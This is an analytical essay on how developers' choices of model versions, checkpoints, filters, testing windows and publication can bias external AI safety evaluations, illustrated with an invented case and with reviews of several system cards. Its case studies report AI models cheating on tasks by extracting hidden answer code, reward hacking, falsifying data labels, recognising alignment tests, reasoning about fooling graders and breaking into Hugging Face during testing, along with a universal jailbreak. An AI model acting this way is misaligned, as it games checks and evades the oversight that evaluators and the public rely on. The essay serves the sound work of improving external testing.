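# How developers' choice of models and checkpoints can bias external AI safety testing

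## How outside testing of AI models works

Companies that build large AI models often let outside organisations test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually in the last weeks before a launch. These organisations, called external evaluators, are a handful of specialised private groups and a few government agencies. METR measures how much work AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK government's AI Security Institute covers several of these risks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given such groups early access since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

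The results help the developer decide whether to launch, and give governments, customers and the public more reliable evidence than the developer's claims. But each result describes one version of a model under one set of conditions, and by launch day a developer has many versions to choose from.

### From a training run to a product

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as feeding the model huge amounts of text and other data over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then shape the base model for use in post-training, by training it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They typically alternate between post-training and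 testing until the results meet their specifications, so the model is still changing while people test it.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. The one that users get is the release checkpoint. A single training run can produce many checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of pre-training, used 37 checkpoints of a small model from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of fully open models. These were spaced 1,000 steps apart, from step 0 to step 36,000. Pre-training for that model runs to about 1.9 million steps, so the same spacing throughout would yield about 1,900 checkpoints.

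A model's name can cover many saved copies, in part because developers can post-train one base model in several ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the next generation, whose developers released all their intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces three lines of post-training from a single base model. One produces a model for explicit reasoning, another produces a model for conversation, and the third applies reinforcement learning directly, without fine-tuning first.

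The copies can differ a lot. On a benchmark of how-to procedures in *How2Everything* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.09 early in pre-training and 10.43 at the end. Its score rose to 22.29 after midtraining, a stage on more specialised data, and to 27.36 after post-training. The one-billion-parameter version's score, however, fell from 6.39 to 5.96 during post-training. These figures span entire training runs, so two checkpoints from the last weeks before a launch probably differ much less.

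Post-training also shapes most of how the model responds to users, including its refusal of harmful requests. Developers can train a helpful-only version that refuses few or no requests. They use this version to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

An AI product combines model weights with a configuration, which is everything else that affects behaviour. The configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text), the tools, the reasoning effort, and the filters that block certain inputs or outputs. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

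Two different systems can run on the same weights. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers, and its *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that their weights are identical. Fable blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos may answer. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

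How a model is configured for a test affects what it can do as well as what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

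### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. METR's time-horizon measure, for example, estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours at first, but fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring.

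A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead people to block its deployment or make it unlearn what it knew, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly in nearly every case. But Apollo also found that in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. This makes the good result harder to interpret.

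Safeguard evaluations test how well refusals, filters and monitoring protect against misuse. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, separates capability, propensity and safeguard testing along much the same lines. Each kind of test requires a different version of the model. Refusals get in the way of a capability evaluation, so the tester wants a helpful-only version or one with the filters off, plus a generous budget. That version would be useless for a safeguard evaluation because the safeguards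 have been removed. Propensities come largely from post-training, so testing them requires the release checkpoint, or something very close to it, with realistic tools.

Giving testers a version of a model that no customer will ever use can be a normal part of outside testing. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. OpenAI let cybersecurity and biosafety testers try GPT-5 with and without its safety mitigations. Readers need to know which version produced each result.

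### A typical engagement, step by step

Outside testing starts when a developer invites a tester of its choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of the end of 2025 and found that developers took part voluntarily and granted access at their own discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its member firms carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to each firm's judgement.

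The developer can also decide what kind of help it wants from outsiders. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran its own experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further, and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. It chose this arrangement because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure for experiments of that size, but it meant that the reviewers were judging evidence the developer had produced.

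Next, the developer and the evaluator privately negotiate a confidentiality agreement, case by case, which sets the scope of the work, the access and the right to publish. OpenAI's contracts, for instance, treat unreleased "versions and snapshots" as confidential. An evaluator can refuse the terms, but then it doesn't see the model. The two sides also discuss payment at this stage. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment doesn't depend on the result.

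The evaluator then gets access to the model, nearly always through an interface (an API) that accepts prompts and returns outputs while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data, and white-box access opens the internals fully. Black-box access can include checkpoints from several points in training, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to turn filters on or off. The developer decides which of these to provide and which checkpoint answers the prompts. Unless the evaluator has staff who work inside the developer and can use its internal systems, it knows the model only through this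 interface and whatever the developer tells it.

Evaluators can be unsure what they are testing even when nobody means to mislead them. Brundage and colleagues list cases in which providers switched to compressed or weaker models under heavy load without notice, and others in which mid-test updates invalidated earlier results. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of an earlier Claude release could not readily tell whether a top-class model or a lesser one was answering under the same name.

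The developer also sets the testing window. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that real windows were often much shorter; METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. In a short window, evaluators mostly run tests they already have, with little time to build new ones or repeat those that broke. But Charnock and colleagues also warn that over 20 days the model may change so much that the tested version is too different from the deployed one. When the launch date is fixed, a longer window often means testing a less finished model.

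While the evaluator has access to the model, it picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model, and scores the results. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods.

The evaluator writes up its findings and the developer reviews the draft. OpenAI checks for confidential material and factual errors, and its contracts require its written approval before the evaluator publishes anything about an unreleased model. Review is reasonable because a report on biological weapons or software flaws could itself do harm, but it also gives the developer a veto over the publication of findings about its own models.

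Developers usually publish the results of outside testing as a passage in the system card, the document on testing and risks that accompanies a new model. The developer decides what goes in. Some evaluators publish a longer report of their own, within the terms of the agreement. Brundage and colleagues found this reporting sparse and inconsistent. System cards often left out the methods, and some did not name the evaluators. The developer also decides whether to launch the model.

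### What a passed test is supposed to show

A favourable result in a system card does not necessarily mean that an outside tester judged the model to have passed. METR stated that its work on Mythos 5.1 gathered evidence about the model's abilities and was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic itself concluded that the model fell below the threshold. Readers of such a result are nonetheless likely to infer that the tested version passed and that the system in use is therefore safe.

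Even if the pass is genuine, the conclusion needs two more premises. The first, which evaluators constantly debate, is that the test is a good measure of the danger. The second, which usually goes unstated, is that V represents the system in use. This representativeness premise is a special case of what the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls external validity, or whether results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. The network's guide applies external validity mainly to prompts and tasks, which should resemble real use, while the representativeness premise applies it to the system being tested.

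A reassuring test result applies to the system in use if the tested version is no safer than that system in the respect the test measures, even if the two differ. For example, if a helpful-only version cannot complete a dangerous laboratory task, a release version with the same knowledge plus refusals and filters cannot either, and these safeguards add a margin of safety.

Suppose the helpful-only version dates from six weeks before launch, and the developer spent those weeks training the model to plan experiments. The missing refusals still make the test stricter than real use, but the test doesn't measure the ability added by the later training. Whether the premise holds then depends on whether the missing refusals or the missing training makes the larger difference, and the test can't determine which does.

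A test result can apply to some users and not others, because developers configure the same model differently for different groups. A test showing that Fable's filters stop an attack supports a conclusion about the general public, but not about the vetted customers who use the same weights under the name Mythos. Brundage and colleagues argue that even an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

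A selection effect is a gap between a reported result and the truth about the system in use, caused by how someone chose which version to test or which result to report. The gap can be unintentional. Scheduling outside testing before the last round of training can produce the same gap as deliberately choosing the best-behaved checkpoint.

Three other problems can make results misleading even when the evaluator tests the release checkpoint in the configuration that users get. A tester who can only send prompts may miss an ability that further training or examining the model's internals would have revealed. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 5's internals largely distinguished tests from real use, but Anthropic reported only modest effects on its behaviour.

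## List the choices the developer made

To judge how broadly a finding from external testing applies, an evaluator can start by listing the developer's choices. Seven matter most, and for each one the evaluator can ask a question that can expose a problem.

| Choice | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Model | Which models do you use internally or plan to launch soon, and which of them can outsiders test? |
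| Training run | How many runs or branches led to this model, and why did you abandon the others? |
| Checkpoint | When did you save the tested copy, and what training comes after it? |
| Configuration | How do the prompt, tools, reasoning effort, budget and filters differ from what each group of users gets? |
| Timing | Who set the dates, and which tests did they rule out? |
| Evaluator | Which other groups did you approach, and why did they not take part? |
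| Publication | Which results does the published account leave out, and who decided that? |

For every row, it also matters which test results the developer had already seen when it made the choice. A developer that fixed the version and dates before seeing any results could not have chosen them based on those results, though its schedule may still bias the finding.

### How each choice can skew a finding

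A developer can keep its most worrying model out of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues note that a company may use a dangerous system only internally, or sell it only to selected customers, so tests of public products miss it. At the end of 2025 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before launch. Industry comparisons based on published results therefore over-represent the companies that volunteer for testing.

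The training run matters because developers repair models during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly. The developer can fix the faulty scoring and restart from an earlier copy, creating a new branch of the run, or keep the current copy and add training meant to overwrite the behaviour. The added training may remove the cause or only the visible signs, and a tester who sees only the final copy may be unable to tell which. Apollo wants developers to record what they saw at each branch point and what they did about it. It plans to sell or supply training-run assessments itself. It also says it is very uncertain whether scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) is easier to detect during training.

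When testers use an earlier checkpoint, the direction of the error depends on what training came afterwards. Three more weeks of coding practice will probably make the earlier hacking score too low, while the same amount of refusal training will make the earlier safeguard result too harsh. The checkpoint's date is therefore of little use without a description of the later training.

A model's configuration can hide its abilities. If the model refuses a dangerous task and the scorer records a failure, a working safeguard looks like a lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the system prompt, partly so that they can tell refusal from inability. Testers can also miss abilities that specialised training would bring out. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should train versions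 specifically for dangerous tasks and test those. He found that only OpenAI had committed to this, with limited evidence that it had followed through.

Special treatment can also distort a test. An evaluator needs generous usage limits to measure a model's ability, but needs an ordinary account to check whether the company catches abusive customers, because the company may react differently if it knows the account belongs to a tester.

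The length of the testing window limits how thoroughly testers can examine a model. UK AISI's 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, manual testing follows for another week or two, and the most thorough expert testing can take several more weeks. A one-week window ends just when a surprising result should lead to closer study. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and often share a single connection with a strict usage cap. Short windows tend to make a model look safer whatever the test measures, because testers have less time to draw out abilities, catch rare misbehaviour or find a way past the filters.

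When a developer chooses an evaluator, it also chooses a method and a speciality, so a biology group will not find a hacking problem. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. They also warn that evaluators who need access to the next model may soften their conclusions about the current one. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." The incentive is clear, but these accounts are weaker evidence than an example of a softened finding.

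The developer's last choice is what to publish, and this can undo careful work at every earlier stage. A developer that reports results only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Two arrangements help a little. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces four months of work inside OpenAI by a team of six, and includes OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then learn what the evaluators could not examine, even if some findings stay confidential.

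### Which version flatters which test

A developer that wanted a reassuring result would need a different version for each kind of evaluation.

| Version tested | Capability evaluation | Propensity evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Flattering: later training adds ability | Often unflattering: faults remain | Unflattering: refusal training is incomplete |
| Late checkpoint after repairs | Close to the truth | Flattering if repairs hid a fault without curing it | Close to the truth for refusals |
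| Release checkpoint with every filter on | Flattering if the scorer counts refusals as inability | Usually little effect | Flattering if some users get weaker filters |
| Helpful-only version | Least flattering, if it is as recent as the release checkpoint | Says little | Says almost nothing |

A single version of a model rarely looks safe in tests of capabilities, tendencies and safeguards alike, because training changes all three together. A partly trained version that does badly at hacking will often fail against simple attacks too, and it still has harmful tendencies that later training would remove. A company that gave this version to every evaluator would get a reassuring capability score but poor safeguard results.

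There are exceptions. A weak model may look honest because it lacks the skill to deceive anyone. A heavily filtered release version can look good in all three columns if the capability tester mistakes its refusals for inability, although reading the transcripts should catch that. The bias can also reverse when a developer gains from a bad score, as has happened with some vehicle fuel tests.

Giving different versions to different testers creates a bigger loophole. Developers have good reasons to do this, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests it. But a company could supply an April version for the capability test, a repaired June version for the propensity test and its strictest filters for the safeguard test. Each choice would look like normal practice, yet the system card would combine the best results of three systems that nobody uses. The evaluator should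 ask how each version relates to the release checkpoint.

Scores from helpful-only versions are especially easy to misread. Even if a version is recent enough that the released model can't be more capable, its score is only a lower limit on its true ability, because better prompts, tools or further training might have raised the score. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to draw out the model's full ability.

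Tests of the helpful-only version reveal little about how the released model behaves, since the training that removed its refusals may have changed other behaviors too. Developers often train helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no checkpoint that is fully helpful but not yet trained to refuse. They then have to build the helpful-only version separately, which makes it more likely to differ from the released model.

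### Results before and after safety measures

A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model without refusals or filters, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests it with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report both, since either result can mislead on its own.

Their argument depends on reading the two results together. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to launch, even with downloadable weights. If it lacks the abilities but refuses poorly, it may still be safe, but the developer has learned that its safeguards won't be good enough for a stronger model. A model that has dangerous abilities but refuses well may be acceptable through an interface the company controls, as long as nobody steals the weights or trains the refusals away.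 If it has the abilities and refuses poorly, its safeguards need work before any launch.

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models with chemistry questions. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. Then they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and measured how often each model helped.

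GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, against 10–15% for o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on knowledge, at 55% and 45% respectively. o1 therefore looks similar to GPT-4o on knowledge scores alone, but to Gemini on compliance rates alone. The models are old and the sample is small (the difference between 10% and 15% is about two questions), but the example still shows that models with similar scores on one measure can differ widely on another.

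Few developers published both numbers when Bowen and colleagues surveyed the system cards of models from 2024:

- OpenAI compared o1 before and after mitigations in detail.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude for dangerous knowledge, without saying how often it still refused, and did not report results with the safeguards on.
- Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with mitigations in place.
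- Meta published one sentence about weapons risks for Llama 3.1, which did not say which version it had tested. In its hacking tests, models supposedly "without guardrails" still refused some requests.
- DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for V3, and Alibaba only a brief check of how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests.

Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK institute, mostly tested post-mitigation versions. Access has since improved, but readers benefit only if the developer publishes both results and says whether they come from the same checkpoint.

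A developer might argue that it need not measure a model's refusals if the model cannot do serious harm even without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal rates help everyone prepare for the next, more capable model. That is a reason to measure refusals, but it more or less concedes that the launch decision can be made without them. A better reason is that a developer that must always publish both the capability result and the refusal rate cannot decide afterwards which one to show.

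Security is a more serious objection, because a helpful-only version is dangerous to create and store. Bowen and colleagues propose strict access controls, and confidential reports to government institutes when public details would help attackers. They also accept that their scheme mainly addresses misuse. If a model deceives its testers, comparing it with and without refusals may reveal very little.

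### Deadlines, unfinished training and security

An honest company can produce every gap on the checklist. For example, it may want outsiders to test exactly the model it will sell, but that checkpoint doesn't exist until training ends, and each day of testing after that delays the launch. Competition pushes the company to avoid the delay by giving testers an earlier checkpoint that differs somewhat from the released model.

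Security is another reason for developers to limit access. Outsiders with a helpful-only version could misuse it or leak what they learn, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the company needs skilled staff to run the safeguards against this. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. A company may therefore turn away a small evaluator with good questions because its security is weak, without intending to avoid the questions.

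Early access also gives developers time to fix what testers find. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK and US government institutes have found problems in pre-launch testing that developers fixed before release. A tester who first sees the model two days before launch can do little more than describe its problems.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and the model could cause harm during internal use. METR therefore wants tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. A 2026 incident supports this: OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because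 the problem arose much earlier in development.

For those risks, an intermediate checkpoint is the right thing to test, because it is the system in use inside the company. But if the results are applied to the launch version, an early hacking score may understate the danger, and a jailbreak that the developer has since blocked may overstate it. It makes sense to test early, so that there is time for fixes, and then repeat the most important tests on the release checkpoint.

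### Why bias needs no intent

A developer's choice of checkpoint can bias test results whatever the motive, if the choice is related to the results. For example, a company might always send evaluators the checkpoint saved three weeks before launch and always spend those weeks training the model on coding. Even if nobody looks at the scores when choosing the checkpoint, every published hacking score will be too low for the launched model. Averaging over ten launches won't help, because the errors are all in the same direction.

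Ordinary fixes can have a similar effect. A developer might see a model reasoning about how to fool its graders, add training on nicer-looking reasoning, and test again. Each round is reasonable, but Apollo Research argues that after enough of them, the process becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to produce clean reasoning for its inspectors. Passing the test is then weaker evidence than it was in the first round.

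Developers can also filter out evaluators without intending to. If they renew contracts with the groups they find easy to work with, the most demanding groups may gradually stop appearing in system cards.

Motive still matters when choosing a remedy. A company with an awkward schedule will usually explain it when asked and may agree to a second test, while one that picks versions by their scores has a reason to answer vaguely and look for ways around each new rule. The follow-up question about which results the developer had already seen best distinguishes the two. But a reader who only wants to know whether a finding holds for the system in use has to make the same correction in both cases.

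### An invented case

Suppose a company, Alder, plans to launch a model, Tern, on 26 June. An outside evaluator gets access for ten business days, from 1 to 12 June. A helpful-only version of Tern solves 11 of 40 hacking tasks. The standard version conceals a failure from the user in 2 of 100 long assignments. Tern's filters stop 97 of 100 attacks. The evaluator then fills in the checklist.

| Choice | Alder's answer | Likely effect |
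|---|---|---|
| Model | Staff also use a larger model, Tern Max, which no outsider has tested | The results do not cover Tern Max |
| Training run | In April one branch often concealed failures, so Alder returned to an earlier copy and added honesty training | May flatter the honesty result |
| Checkpoint | The standard version dates from 29 May and the helpful-only version from 8 May; coding practice continues until 19 June | Understates hacking ability |
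| Configuration | The test used the strictest filters; business customers will get looser ones | Overstates protection for those customers |
| Timing | The launch date fixed the ten days, which left no time to write new tasks | May understate every problem |
| Evaluator | A second group wanted to train the model further, and Alder declined on security grounds | Loses a tougher hacking test |
| Publication | The system card will leave out the three successful attacks, because Alder has since blocked them | Hides how the filters failed |

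"Tern passed outside testing" would be a poor summary, although nobody at Alder has tried to mislead anyone. The hacking score comes from a checkpoint with six fewer weeks of training than the model going on sale. The 40 hacking tasks run automatically, so the evaluator can ask to repeat them after 19 June on the release checkpoint, with the filters off and refusals counted separately from failures.

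The honesty result needs a different check. If Alder still has the abandoned April branch, the evaluator can run the same 100 assignments on it. If the test finds few concealed failures there too, it is probably not sensitive enough to provide much evidence about Tern. If it finds many, the low figure for the current version is stronger evidence that it rarely conceals failures, though the evaluator should still try assignments that look nothing like the honesty training.

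To test the filters, the evaluator can repeat the three successful attacks and a sample of the failed ones at the setting business customers will get. If Alder refuses all of this, the evaluator can still ask to publish the dates and settings next to each score and to state plainly that nobody outside the company has tested Tern Max.

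## Find out which version was tested

Alder filled in its own checklist, but for real models readers have to piece the answers together from system cards, evaluators' reports and a few surveys. Enough has been published since late 2024 to do this for several releases. The developer supplied the tested version in every case below, so the useful comparisons are how close that version was to the release checkpoint, how long outsiders had it, and how clearly anyone reported these details.

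| Model | Version that outsiders tested | Dates | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Several snapshots; METR had "an earlier checkpoint" | October to early December 2024 | Apollo could not see the hidden reasoning |
| o3-mini | Near-final checkpoint | Jailbreak contest on 4 January 2025 | Red teamers' copy could browse the web and run code |
| o3 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Longest access was over two weeks | With filters, without filters, and helpful-only |
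| GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | Two pre-release checkpoints | 2 to 9 April 2026 | Biology filter off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Report dated 26 June 2026 | Reasoning visible |
| GPT-6 Astra (Apollo) | "Near-final, representative" version | Three days, before a launch on 3 September 2026 | Reasoning visible for two of the three days |

### The near-final checkpoint of o1

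OpenAI launched o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) names a near-final checkpoint and a release checkpoint. It ran its own tests of refusals and jailbreaks on the release checkpoint. The near-final checkpoint went through outside red teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful behaviour, and the tests for catastrophic risks that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. The evidence on whether o1 was dangerous therefore came from an earlier version than the one released.

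OpenAI reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of o1's responses, but this figure seems to come from o1-preview, an earlier release. OpenAI describes running the monitor over about 100,000 o1-preview responses.

OpenAI judged that the near-final results still applied because the base model had not changed and the later training was incremental, mostly improving how well o1 followed instructions and formats.

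The hacking scores in the same card make that hard to accept. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, the near-final o1 solved 46% of the high-school-level ones, 13% of the college-level ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, a skill it then improved before release. METR saw a similar problem in the earlier checkpoint it tested, and estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. Better instruction-following would probably have turned some of those failures into successes.

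The risk rating may still have been right. OpenAI had rated o1-preview low risk for hacking despite its higher scores, so the released o1 could have scored a fair amount higher without changing category. But the only score readers have probably understates how well the released o1 could hack, and they have no estimate of by how much.

Within days, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that o1 did worse than o1-preview on OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the released o1 was better than the checkpoint behind those scores, and that he wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this better. The defence in that exchange was that progress was fast, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do.

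The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rightly objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that this reasoning is backwards, because certifying that a model is not dangerous requires an upper limit on its abilities, and testing a weaker version can only give a lower limit. The defence would work if the tested checkpoint had been stronger than the released one, but by Roon's own account it was weaker.

Mowshowitz also got some of the versions wrong. He assumed that METR had tested the final o1 and that the refusal tests had used the older checkpoint, but according to OpenAI's card it was the other way round. He was going through the card section by section, and had finished a first draft before he realised that many of the results weren't about the released model. Each score in a system card needs its own version label, because even a close reader can confuse the versions when there is only a general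 statement near the front.

### o3-mini and o3

OpenAI reused far fewer results from a near-final checkpoint for its next model, o3-mini. In the system card, dated 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) again names a near-final checkpoint and a launched one, and again explains that the base model was the same and the later changes were small. Only the results from red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants came from the near-final version. OpenAI ran everything else on the launched model. It probably didn't repeat the red teaming and persuasion tests because tests that need people are slow to redo.

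The argument from an unchanged base model is weakest for red teaming, because resistance to attack comes mainly from post-training, which OpenAI had changed. In a public jailbreak contest run with the security firm Gray Swan on 4 January, 3.6% of attacks on the near-final o3-mini succeeded, compared with 1.9% for o1. The launched version may have done better or worse than the near-final one, and readers can't tell which from the description "small incremental improvements".

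For o3, which followed in April 2025, OpenAI gave outsiders both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. It reported this in answer to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. With both versions, an evaluator can start early and repeat the important tests on the launch candidate. OpenAI named each evaluator and the subject it covered, but didn't say which checkpoint each finding came from. It said the UK institute had "an early version of the safeguards", so at least that part of the testing covered something OpenAI was still building.

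In the same questionnaire, OpenAI answered that its right of approval covers only pre-launch results, and that evaluators may publish freely on tests they run independently on the deployed model. Evaluators can therefore repeat their pre-launch tests on the public model after launch, which ensures they test the released checkpoint and requires nobody's permission. This works for propensity and safeguard evaluations, but not for capability evaluations that need a helpful-only version, because the public never gets one.

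Evaluators may get very little time with a model. Two outside groups had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, for less than a week, which was about enough time to run only automated tests.

### GPT-5.5: dated checkpoints and a late repair

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is unusually easy to interpret because it gives the dates of access, the number of checkpoints and the state of the filters. SecureBio tested two checkpoints and ran its four question-and-answer benchmarks on the newer one, at a very high reasoning effort. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints. Its virology test score of 52.0% therefore comes from the newer checkpoint, while its remarks on refusals draw on both. SecureBio attributes one worrying exchange, about modifying viruses, to the older checkpoint alone, so it is unclear whether the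 released product behaves the same way. The labels "Pre-Release Checkpoint 1" and "2" show the order of the two versions, but not how much training separated either from release.

The configuration limited what SecureBio could learn. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks biological content, but the model could still refuse requests. It refused nothing on the virology test. On a task about getting DNA orders past a supplier's screening, it refused fully or partly 23% of the time. It also refused so much of a protein-design benchmark that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. Testing a helpful-only version would have reduced the problem on both tasks.

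SecureBio also noticed that the refusal figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were not comparable, because the GPT-5.4 figure included the company's filters and the GPT-5.5 figure did not. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts, but given the mismatch, SecureBio declined to conclude anything about refusals in the deployed system. Comparing models therefore requires checking which version produced each score.

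The UK institute had a different problem with the same release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says that the institute's specialists took six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that red-teaming campaigns with outside participants had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. The institute was unable to verify that configuration, so its own result describes only the earlier safeguards.

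Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word. That is a little harsh given the outside campaigns, though OpenAI arranged those and reported their results. OpenAI was right to fix the vulnerability at once, but a short retest of the final configuration would have shown whether the fix worked.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: the right version, and a number nobody trusts

METR got about as close to the released product as an outsider can when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning, and a version with refusals removed, which it calls "railfree". It also gave METR a guide to setting up its coding tools and answered questions about safety-relevant facts inside the company. Most of the gaps in the o1 evaluation were gone, including one METR had complained about, that it didn't know which tool formats the model had learned.

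METR still could not produce a time-horizon measurement it trusted. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave about 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Testing the right checkpoint removes one source of error, but in this case the cheating caused a larger one.

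The publication terms also left room for selection, because OpenAI had its usual right to approve METR's post. METR says that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had worked under the same terms on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November. Readers therefore see only the posts that OpenAI approved. There is no sign that OpenAI ever withheld approval, though a refusal would also be confidential.

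### System cards in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks after METR's report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much more careful than the o1 card about labeling the versions that outside groups tested, but it shows that some evaluators still had very little time.

Apollo had three days to test Astra, while METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI calls the model Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version", but readers need to check whether it was representative. Apollo's main result looked excellent: in a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one high effort setting, and 51% at the maximum, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo held that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the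 model's alignment in either direction. To its credit, OpenAI printed this caveat beside the result.

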